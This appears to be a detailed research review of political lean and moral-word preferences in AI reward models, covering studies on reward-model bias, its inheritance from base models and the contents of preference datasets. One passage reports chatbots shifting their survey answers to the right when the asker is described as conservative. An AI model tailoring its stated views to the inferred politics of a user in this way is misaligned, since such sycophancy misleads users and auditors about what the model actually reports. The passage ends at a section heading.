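Ordinary preference data contain many subjective judgements, so Fulay and colleagues instead trained reward models on pairs of statements, one true and one false. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to elicit common misconceptions from models; SciQ, which covers science; FEVER, which has claims about people and things from Wikipedia; and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In one SciQ pair, the ozone layer protects the earth from UV radiation in the true statement and from pollution in the false one.

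They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, left-leaning statements received the higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left. If the results were independent and equally likely to lean either way, at least 11 would lean left only about 0.3% of the time. They are not independent, however, because every combination scored the same statements and used a Pythia base model. Christian and colleagues found in 2026 that reward models' values vary with their base models, so all 12 could have inherited the same lean from Pythia.

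Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content in the training data could explain the result. They searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches, finding some political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Only a few items had a possible political lean, such as a question whose answer blamed human actions for recent global warming. A second search, using GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little. Before training, the researchers removed the political items they had found, so those items can't explain the result.

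The researchers also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-wing statements both contained more words like "no" and "not", a reward model could learn to score those words lower and lean left as a side effect. They trained a much simpler program, an n-gram baseline, on each dataset. It rates new text by how often its sequences of up to three words occurred in true and in false statements. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the baseline's lean resembled that of the reward models, so style is the most likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, the baseline's lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

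However, the baseline can only detect style that consists of particular words. Of the ten false FEVER statements that the researchers print as samples, seven deny or restrict something, with words such as "refused", "incapable" and "only", while none of the ten true statements does. A neural network might learn from such data that restrictive statements tend to be false. Unlike an n-gram counter, it might then mark down a statement that investment in public transport should be minimised, even if it never saw the word "minimised" in training.

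Training the same models to reward the false statements would help narrow down the cause. If the lean then moved to the right, the models must have learned it from some difference between the true and false statements. If they still leaned left, the base model would be the more likely source.

There is some evidence that pretraining is one source of models' political lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the datasets behind several open models. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (*r* = 0.88). However, eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show that the documents caused the models' stances.

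Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not one of the study's authors, suggested a more general mechanism in MIT News' *Study*. Because a language model is a single network with entangled internal representations, training it for one task can bring out unintended biases.

### How the lean varies by topic

Fulay and colleagues used a regression to find out which topics had the largest lean. It predicts a statement's score from the reward model, the topic, the political side and the combination of topic and side. For the three public models, the main effect of political side is −0.516, where a negative number means that left statements score higher. Each topic also has an adjustment, which has to be added to the main effect to get the gap on that topic:

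$$\text{taxation: } -0.516 + 0.641 = +0.125 \qquad \text{climate change: } -0.516 - 0.855 = -1.371$$

So the public models lean slightly right on taxation and much further left on climate change than the main effect alone would suggest. For the reward models trained on facts, the main effect is −0.050. The same sums give these gaps:

| Topic | Gap in public models | Gap in fact-trained models |
|---|---|---|
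| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Animal rights | −1.359 | −0.013 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

The right lean on taxation in the public models may be due to chance. The main effect in a regression like this is normally the gap on one baseline topic, and an adjustment is the difference between another topic's gap and that one. The adjustment's variance is then roughly the sum of the variances of the two gaps. The reported standard errors are 0.182 for the taxation adjustment and 0.139 for the main effect, so the standard error of the taxation gap itself is about

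$$\sqrt{0.182^2 - 0.139^2} \approx 0.117$$

The 95% interval for the gap of 0.125 runs from about −0.11 to 0.36, which includes zero. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many TwinViews pairs express similar opinions in slightly different words. The left lean on climate change is far too large for this extra uncertainty to matter.

Fulay and colleagues describe the lean as weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty, but by these sums it reverses on the death penalty only in the fact-trained models. In the public models, left statements on that topic still score 0.483 higher. The topics with large leans also differ between the two groups of models. Across all 15 topics in the regression, the correlation between the two sets of adjustments is only about 0.16. If one cause, such as a shared association between left-wing views and truth, produced the lean in both groups, the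 topics should match more closely.

Every reward model has its own scale, so the main effects of −0.516 for the public models and −0.050 for the fact-trained ones don't mean that the public models are ten times as biased. Pooling scores from three public models also gives the most weight to the model with the widest spread, unless the researcher rescales the scores first.

### Position and frame change together

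The left and right statements in each TwinViews pair share a topic but little else. In the pair about clean energy, the left statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right statement says that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The two differ in position, factual claims, moral concern and tone. A reward model that favours optimistic sentences would score the left statement higher, whatever it had learned about politics. A reward model might also score one side higher because that side's factual claims are more accurate, which may not be an error.

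To separate position from frame, an auditor would need to write each position in more than one frame. For family leave, the smallest such set has four statements:

| Position | Care frame | Liberty frame |
|---|---|---|
| Required by law | Employers should have to offer paid family leave, because every newborn needs a parent's care. | Employers should have to offer paid family leave, because parents should be free to raise their own children. |
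| Left to employers | Employers should choose whether to offer paid family leave, because small firms have to look after all their staff. | Employers should choose whether to offer paid family leave, because firms and workers should be free to agree their own terms. |

Comparing two statements in the same row gives the effect of the frame, and comparing two in the same column gives the effect of position. A pair like those in TwinViews typically compares the top left statement with the bottom right one. If the left position adds *p* to the score and the care frame adds *f*, that comparison measures *p* + *f*. A gap of 0.5 could come entirely from position, entirely from the frame, or from opposite preferences, such as 0.8 for the left position and −0.3 for the care frame.

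GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs, and it may have written more natural sentences for one side than the other. Fulay and colleagues say they can't rule out a systematic difference in style. They also note that their idea of left and right is Western, and mostly American.

### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Elle compared the scores of seven reward models with the opinions of real people. The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, on subjects from science to personal relationships, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

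$$\text{share of answer } i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Elle then compared these shares with the shares of people in each group who chose each answer. Most OpinionQA answers have an order, such as "very good" to "very bad", so Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and by how many steps, to turn it into the other. Dividing this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match.

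Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, a second dataset that records people's feedback on chatbot answers, Elle measured distance with a formula for unordered answers. Alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model.

However, the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. The reward models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. People with incomes below $30,000 and people who identified with neither main party also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but much lower for regions (0.45) and levels of education (0.42),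 so the result about Southerners and less educated people is less secure than the result about income.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a person in the prompt, using a short self-introduction, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question about the person with its answer. Successful steering would let developers use one reward model to represent many groups, but the descriptions had little effect (effect sizes between 0.064 and 0.148), and most models matched a group better without them. On a test of stereotypes, steering made two reward models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

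Chatbots seem to respond more to this kind of information. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six of them, and their answers to survey questions moved to the right when the prompt described the person asking as a conservative Republican. The ones that leaned furthest left by default moved the most. The two tests are not equivalent, because Elle described the person answering the question rather than the person asking it.

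### How both results can hold

A single reward model could produce both Elle's results and those of Fulay and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. The results seem contradictory because Southerners and people without degrees vote Republican more often than other Americans.

Suppose a survey question has four answers, ordered from left to right, and a reward model scores them 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. It prefers the more left-wing answer in every possible pair, so a test like TwinViews would find a consistent left lean. Elle's formula turns the scores into shares of about 33%, 27%, 22% and 18%. The alignment with three invented groups of respondents is then:

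| Group | Share choosing each answer, from left to right | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.92 |
| Mixed | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 0.97 |
| Right-wing | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.75 |

The mixed group matches best, even though the reward model always prefers the answer further to the left. The gaps between the model's scores are small, so the formula produces nearly even shares, and the group with the most evenly spread answers comes closest to them. This could explain why people with extreme views ranked low in Elle's study. It might also explain why less educated people ranked high, if their answers were more evenly spread. A researcher could check this by measuring how far each group's answers are from an even split.

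The questions also differ. TwinViews covers only political disputes, while OpinionQA includes questions such as whether robots or computers will do the respondent's kind of work within 30 years. A strong lean on climate change or unions may hardly show in an average over 493 questions. The two studies had only one reward model in common, UltraRM-13b.

Elle's texts are better matched in style than those in TwinViews, because the answers to each question are short and similarly worded. But "a very good thing" and "a very bad thing" express different opinions with almost no moral framing, so Elle's alignment scores are evidence about positions rather than frame effects.

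### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the TwinViews test on reward models from 2025 and 2026. Improvements in reward models may not have changed the lean in any predictable way. Across 24 reward models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (rank correlation 0.56) but gender stereotypes, if anything, less (−0.37). They did not compare left-wing with right-wing texts.

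In a more recent study of finished chatbots, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated the chatbots' default answers on political issues. The answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were all more popular with liberals. GPT's answers had the widest gap, with average approval of 0.72 among people on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. Grok's answers leaned towards liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and towards conservatives on others, such as deportation. Left-leaning reward models could have contributed to these results, but so could pretraining data or the developers' instructions.

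In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding helpfulness can affect a model's political lean. They built a reward from many separately scored criteria, based on Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Helpfulness, liberal argument and conservative argument each had their own weights. They fine-tuned three open models on the candidate answer with the highest reward for each prompt. Another language model then judged whether liberals or conservatives would like the fine-tuned models' answers more.

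Raising the weight on helpfulness had the side effect of making some of the models' answers more liberal. The shift was clearest in Google's Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative argument, but it generally didn't change which models were further left or right. Gaebler and colleagues expected some overlap, because political content and judgements about harm are related. Annotators who choose the more helpful answer might therefore give a reward model a political lean that none of them intended.

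## Do reward models favour particular moral words, and where does that come from?

A political statement's score doesn't show which of its words mattered. Single-word answers avoid this problem. In 2025, Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every item in the models' vocabularies as the answer to a question about value. In a 2026 follow-up, they traced the differences between reward models' rankings of moral words to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text.

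Every reward model scored the same one-word answers, so the studies can show whether two reward models value those words differently, even though content varies from one answer to the next.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Language models process text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000. Christian and colleagues used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the tokens by score. They call this exhaustive token search. Because it covers every token, the top result is the one-token answer that the reward model scores highest.

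Two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data gave their highest scores to very different words. The model built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The model built on Llama put three versions of "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" high.

The scores behind the second list show how much a ranking can exaggerate the differences between words. In lower case, "freedom" scored 3.359 and "love" 2.281, which gives "freedom" a 75% chance of winning a comparison between them under the Bradley–Terry formula. But writing "LOVE" in capitals raised its score by almost a full point, to 3.250, which cuts that chance to 53%.

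The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words often appear in the rejected answers of preference datasets because annotators were marking down hateful text. If so, a word's low score can reflect the texts it appeared in during training more than a judgement about its meaning, and the same could be true of moral words.

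To find out why the lists differed, Christian and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens. Their 2026 paper reports that the base model could account for 27% of the variance in these similarities (*R*² = 0.27). However, the 2025 paper describes a regression that included the developer, the number of parameters and the model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard. In that regression, leaderboard position explained most of the variance, and the effect of the base model was only marginal (*p* < 0.10).

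This doesn't rule out a large effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based reward models were in the top five on the leaderboard, and all six Llama-based ones were between tenth and twentieth place. Base model and leaderboard position are so closely linked that a regression on ten models can hardly separate their effects. That requires reward models that differ only in their base model, which Christian and colleagues trained for the second paper.

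### Common words and words about feelings

Reward models also gave higher scores to words that are common in English. This held in all ten reward models when the question asked for the "best" thing ever, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common than negative ones, which might explain part of the pattern. When Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word is, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

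Annotators have no obvious reason to prefer common words, but a base model learns during pretraining to assign them higher probability. Christian and colleagues therefore suggest that the base model's probabilities influence the reward model's scores. This complicates comparisons between moral foundations within one reward model. "Love" is far more common than "sanctity", so care words might outrank sanctity words for that reason alone. Comparing how two reward models rank the same words avoids most of this problem.

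The ten reward models also differed from people in some consistent ways. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million comparisons from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher, and had the reward models score the same roughly 7,530 items. The models' rankings agreed with the volunteers' at 0.29 on average and with one another's at 0.55, on a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first. The volunteers put "Universe" first, which the models ranked about 320th on average.

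The models tended to rank feelings higher than the volunteers did, and physical things and technology lower. The comparison is rough because the volunteers were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and could look up more information. It still suggests that reward models may favour warm, emotional language whatever their base model. This shared preference could come from the preference data or from something that Llama and Gemma both learned in pretraining.

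### Agency in Llama, communion in Gemma

The 2026 study tested whether the contrast between "freedom" and "love" held for whole categories of words. Christian and colleagues wrote 54 wordings of the question, such as "the best thing in the world" and "the greatest thing of all time". Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. They used 263 words from a psychological dictionary of agency and communion as answers, along with 2,040 from a similar dictionary of the moral foundations. They then found the median rank of the words in each category for each question and reward model.

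On the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "friends" and "relationships" lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, such as the one about "the worst thing ever". The reversal suggests that the scores reflect something about the meaning of the words, because a model that favoured communion words regardless of meaning would rank them high on both kinds of question.

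The differences were medium, with Cohen's *d* between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks are roughly normally distributed, a random result from the group that favours a category would rank above a random result from the other group about 61% of the time.

Llama-based models favour agency only relative to Gemma-based ones, since both groups had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, those tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models. Replacing a Gemma-based reward model with a Llama-based one would therefore probably weaken the preference for the language of relationships rather than reverse it, at least on questions like these.

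Other differences between the reward models could have contributed. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Two of the Gemma-based models were successive versions of the same model.

The sample is also smaller than the reported *p*-values suggest. There are only 210 ways to divide ten models into a group of four and a group of six, so a test that shuffles whole models between the groups can't produce a *p*-value below about 0.005. Christian and colleagues report several below 0.001, so their tests must have counted smaller units, such as individual questions. The 54 questions are close paraphrases, so they are strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording, but they can't show that it would hold for other reward models.

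### Preferences for moral values or just for moral words?

The results for the five moral foundations are harder to interpret. The table shows which group of reward models ranked each category of words higher.

| Words | "Greatest thing" questions | "Worst thing" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
| Fairness | Llama-based | No clear difference |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |
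| Authority | Llama-based | Llama-based |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |

Only care reversed the way agency and communion did. The Gemma-based models ranked loyalty words higher both as the greatest thing and as the worst, and the Llama-based models did the same with authority words. If the models had placed a higher value on those foundations, they should have ranked the words lower as the worst thing. The researchers used only words for the virtues, such as "obedience" and "duty" for authority, so words like "betrayal" can't explain a category's high ranking on the negative questions. For these three foundations, the base model seems to affect how highly a reward model scores the words, whatever the question.

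The first study had already found tokens that scored high as both the best and the worst thing ever, such as "depends" and "sonder" (a recent word for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own). Non-committal answers suit both questions, but that doesn't explain the loyalty words. Those may be more familiar to one base model than to the other, or more like the writing that model saw most in training.

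Both kinds of preference could produce a frame effect. In the lead-pipe example, a reward model that favoured loyalty and one that favoured only its vocabulary might both add points to the ending about a town that "stands by its own". But the second could also add points to an answer that used that vocabulary to criticise loyalty.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit these preferences, the base models should show them too. Christian and colleagues put the same 54 questions to Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer as the next token. They used the 82 nouns from the agency and communion dictionary that are single tokens in both vocabularies. On the positive questions, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions.

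The developers of Llama and Gemma had already trained these versions to follow instructions, which could have introduced the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the test on versions that had only been pretrained, and found the same pattern.

They also compared the two language models with a method that comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Suppose a developer starts with a language model $\pi_1$ and trains it on a reward *r*, with a KL penalty of strength *β*. In theory, the best possible result is a new model

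$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new model is more likely than the old one to give answers with a high reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The second formula works for almost any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. It gives the implicit reward, which is the reward that would have turned the first model into the second. Christian and colleagues used it to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

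The raw ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma gives a scrap of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write that answer. If "Freedom" has a probability of 0.01 in Gemma and 0.20 in Llama, which is a difference that users would notice, the logarithm is only 3.0. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

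$$\text{score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where *p* is the probability in Gemma and *q* the probability in Llama. In this invented example, "Freedom" now scores 0.31, and the code scores almost exactly zero.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive questions with ten authority words, including "obedience", "tradition" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original on questions left out of training. All ten words appeared at the top of the list, and authority virtues were the only category in the moral foundations dictionary with a nonzero score. The measure can therefore detect a change in moral vocabulary, at least one this blunt.

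In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma and seven Llama models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

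However, all 21 comparisons used the same question, and the split between agency and communion was imperfect. "Friend" was the sixth most Llama-like token in the first comparison, although friendship is a typical communion value.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) give separate evidence that moral distinctions form in pretraining. They studied the internal states of 14 language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, seven of which had only been pretrained. To find a direction for each moral foundation in a model's internal space, they averaged the model's internal states while it read short scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and checked whether posts about care, for example, lay further along the care direction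 than other posts did. In all seven pretrained-only models, the method separated the posts for all five foundations, most clearly for authority and least clearly for loyalty.

Later training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. A model can distinguish care from loyalty without preferring either, and Yu and colleagues did not test Gemma or any reward models. Still, their results show that a base model already contains distinctions that a reward model could learn to score, which makes it more plausible that reward models inherit moral preferences from their base models.

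Nobody has yet shown how a tendency to write a word becomes a tendency to reward it. A reward model computes its score from its internal states, not from its next-word probabilities, so the preference must affect the score through those states.

### Reward models that differ only in their base model

The most direct evidence for inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They trained the models in pairs, one starting from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, training order and settings for both. One pair learned from the roughly 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork preference dataset, and other pairs learned from between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and scored its whole vocabulary again.

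The gap between the Skywork pair was widest at the start and shrank over the first four saved versions, as both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and further training did not close the gap.

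Each step used 16 comparisons, so the rankings settled after about 50,000 comparisons, before the models had finished the first of their two passes through the dataset. The later comparisons, both new and repeated, made little difference.

In the Unified Feedback runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and it took about 100,000 or more comparisons to remove most of it. This is hard to reconcile with the early plateau in the Skywork run. One possible explanation is that training programs often take smaller steps as a run goes on, so a model can stop changing while it could still learn more from the data. The Unified Feedback runs also included only one pair of models for each amount of data, so the figure of 100,000 is a rough guide at best.

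It also may not apply to other base models. In an exploratory test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and these favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. On the Skywork data, the gap between Qwen and the other two did not narrow and may have widened. With 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, the Qwen-based model still differed clearly from the Llama-based one.

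Even much larger datasets may not be enough to close the gap between agency and communion. A striking gap remained in two public reward models, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it might have preserved the base model's preferences too. We therefore can't tell from these models what 630,000 comparisons would do under ordinary training.

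The controlled runs are good evidence that the base model causes part of the difference, since nothing else varied within a pair. They are weaker evidence about how long the difference lasts, because the researchers trained only small models. The gap between Llama and Gemma as language models grew with size, so larger reward models might need more comparisons to overcome it.

### From single words to full answers

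Developers train reward models on answers of a sentence to several paragraphs, and don't use them to score one-word answers. The preference data contain little direct evidence about how to score a single word, so the base model's influence might be largest on such inputs. For a full answer about lead pipes, many thousands of comparisons have trained the reward model to score for accuracy, completeness and clear writing, and any inherited preference for "freedom" could be too small to notice.

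But when two full answers are equally accurate, complete and clear, as the four lead-pipe answers are meant to be, the preference data again give the reward model little basis for ranking them, so an inherited preference could decide the order. Which argument is right depends on whether a moral word still affects the score when it is part of a longer text, and the existing evidence on this is indirect.

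In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers that score highly. There are too many possible sequences to score them all, so they used an algorithm that starts with arbitrary text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. One high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "authentic Love" and "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend". The 2026 paper cites these searches as preliminary evidence that the single-word results extend to longer answers. But the searches described in the 2025 paper used one Gemma-based reward model, so they can't show that the difference between Llama and Gemma persists in longer answers. The sequences are also barely grammatical, and a policy with a KL penalty would be very unlikely to write them.

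Some evidence suggests that context matters more than individual words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) used SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of a text contributed to a model's output. The reward models favoured the language of safety, emotional support and harm reduction when it appeared in a suitable context. They also preferred answers that gave constructive guidance to answers that passively accepted harmful behaviour. Those answers differ in content as well as language, so the preference may be what the developers wanted.

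The best evidence about base models and full answers concerns general writing style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took 4,800 answers to real users' questions, written by 24 language models. They calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under Llama, for example, is written in a Llama-like style. They then tested whether this relative probability predicted the answer's scores from five reward models.

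The correlations were weak, averaging around 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Correlations of that size account for at most 4% to 16% of the variance in how the reward models ranked answers. Fein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher.

These results show that reward models can be sensitive to differences between language models in full-length text, but they don't establish inheritance. A reward model could favour a style because the preference data contained many good answers in that style, or because the language model that writes that way gives better answers. The study also didn't cover moral words.

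The choice of base model may matter less for opinions. As described earlier, Elle compared seven reward models with the survey answers of different demographic groups, and the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was fairly consistent across the models. Reward models could favour the same opinions and still differ in whether they score "love" or "freedom" higher.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which reward models score the same full answer rewritten in several moral frames. The pronoun test by Ghazaryan and Dönmez comes closest in method, but it varies gender rather than moral language. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet had a model argue the same dilemmas from five ethical frameworks, but the judge compared arguments only within the same framework.

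A first test could use the reward models that Christian and colleagues released from their controlled runs. These include a pair, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, that were trained on the same Skywork comparisons and differ only in their base model. If the results for single words carry over to full answers, the Gemma-based model should prefer the care version of the lead-pipe advice to the liberty version more strongly than the Llama-based model does.

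## What moral preferences do the preference datasets contain?

Reward models inherit some preferences from their base models and learn others from annotators' choices. They can learn a preference from those choices only if it concerns something that differs between the answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that vary between the two answers in a pair, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which answer the annotator chose. If both answers to a question about grief are secular, an annotator who wanted a religious one can't express that preference, and a reward model can't learn it from that pair.

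Most of the evidence comes from four datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers | Models built by Anthropic |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Visitors to a public website | Usually two different chatbots |
| PRISM | 1,500 people | 21 language models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Mostly one model, with instructions to express diverse values |

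### Values missing from the answers

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary preference datasets offer annotators little choice of values, and introduced a dataset called Community Alignment. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts. The answers varied along two dimensions used in international values surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

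People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which covered only 41% of people's preferences. Four answers sampled from a model in the usual way include at least one traditional answer about 15% of the time and at least one survival answer about 30% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

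Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the missing answers affect training. They replaced the annotators with GPT-4o, which chose the answer that better expressed particular values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on its choices between the original PRISM answers hardly changed. When the answers were more diverse, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen values better than the models before fine-tuning in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o applied the same criterion both times, so the difference came from the answers, which means a dataset can fail to teach a moral preference even if every annotator holds it.

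Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. But Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differ from one another mainly in tone and in whether the chatbot engages with a topic such as abortion, while Community Alignment's differ more in what they recommend and which values they mention.

### From pairs of answers to a list of preferences

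Movva and colleagues find both kinds of preference in three steps. They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then breaks each difference down into an average of four features from a set of 32. A feature's value is positive if the first answer contains more of it and negative if the second does.

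Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example in their emphasis on sustainability. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's labels correlate with the feature's values.

These two steps don't use the annotators' choices. The third step relates each feature to those choices with a regression:

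$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the feature's value, *ℓ* is the difference in length, and *σ* is the function the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a score gap into a probability. The coefficient *β* describes how the feature relates to annotators' choices when the answers are equally long.

Movva and colleagues report the results as changes in win rate, comparing answers that have more of a feature than their rivals with answers that have less. A change of −34 points therefore doesn't mean a fall from 50% to 16%. It means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 33% of the time and its rival about 67%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7. These are some of the results that involve values:

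| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −25 |
| Community Alignment | Does not emphasise community or social ties | +20 |
| Community Alignment | Recommends traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
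| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

### What the sustainability result means

Community Alignment's annotators probably disfavored answers that raised sustainability because it was often irrelevant to the question. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are indifferent to the environment, because 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

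A third example is a question about why remote work is growing. The annotator preferred an answer about personal well-being to one about lower emissions from commuting. Irrelevance is a less convincing explanation here, because lower emissions are a plausible reason for the growth. But the well-being answer may have given the more important cause. Because the two answers make different factual claims, the choice is weak evidence of a preference about moral language.

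Answers about sustainability may also lose because they are impractical. In the same dataset, concrete suggestions that didn't turn the question into an ethical or philosophical one raised the win rate by 36 points. The main regressions adjust only for length, not practicality. But when another regression included the ten strongest features together, all ten remained statistically significant, so impracticality probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

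Two features seem relevant to the moral foundation of authority, but they point in opposite directions. One is the preference for choices that respect authority, though this feature also includes caution. The other is that answers gained 6 points when they did not emphasise tradition, history or cultural heritage, which may have more to do with travel and food than with morality. Neither is evidence of a frame effect, because both features change what the answer recommends or discusses.

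Annotators' preferences also differed. The effect of sustainability on their choices varied with their politics and country, and the effect of respect for authority varied with their country. Movva and colleagues estimate an average sustainability coefficient of −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between annotators. If the coefficients are normally distributed, about 10% of annotators favoured answers that emphasised sustainability. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn the majority's preference.

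### Neutrality and refusals

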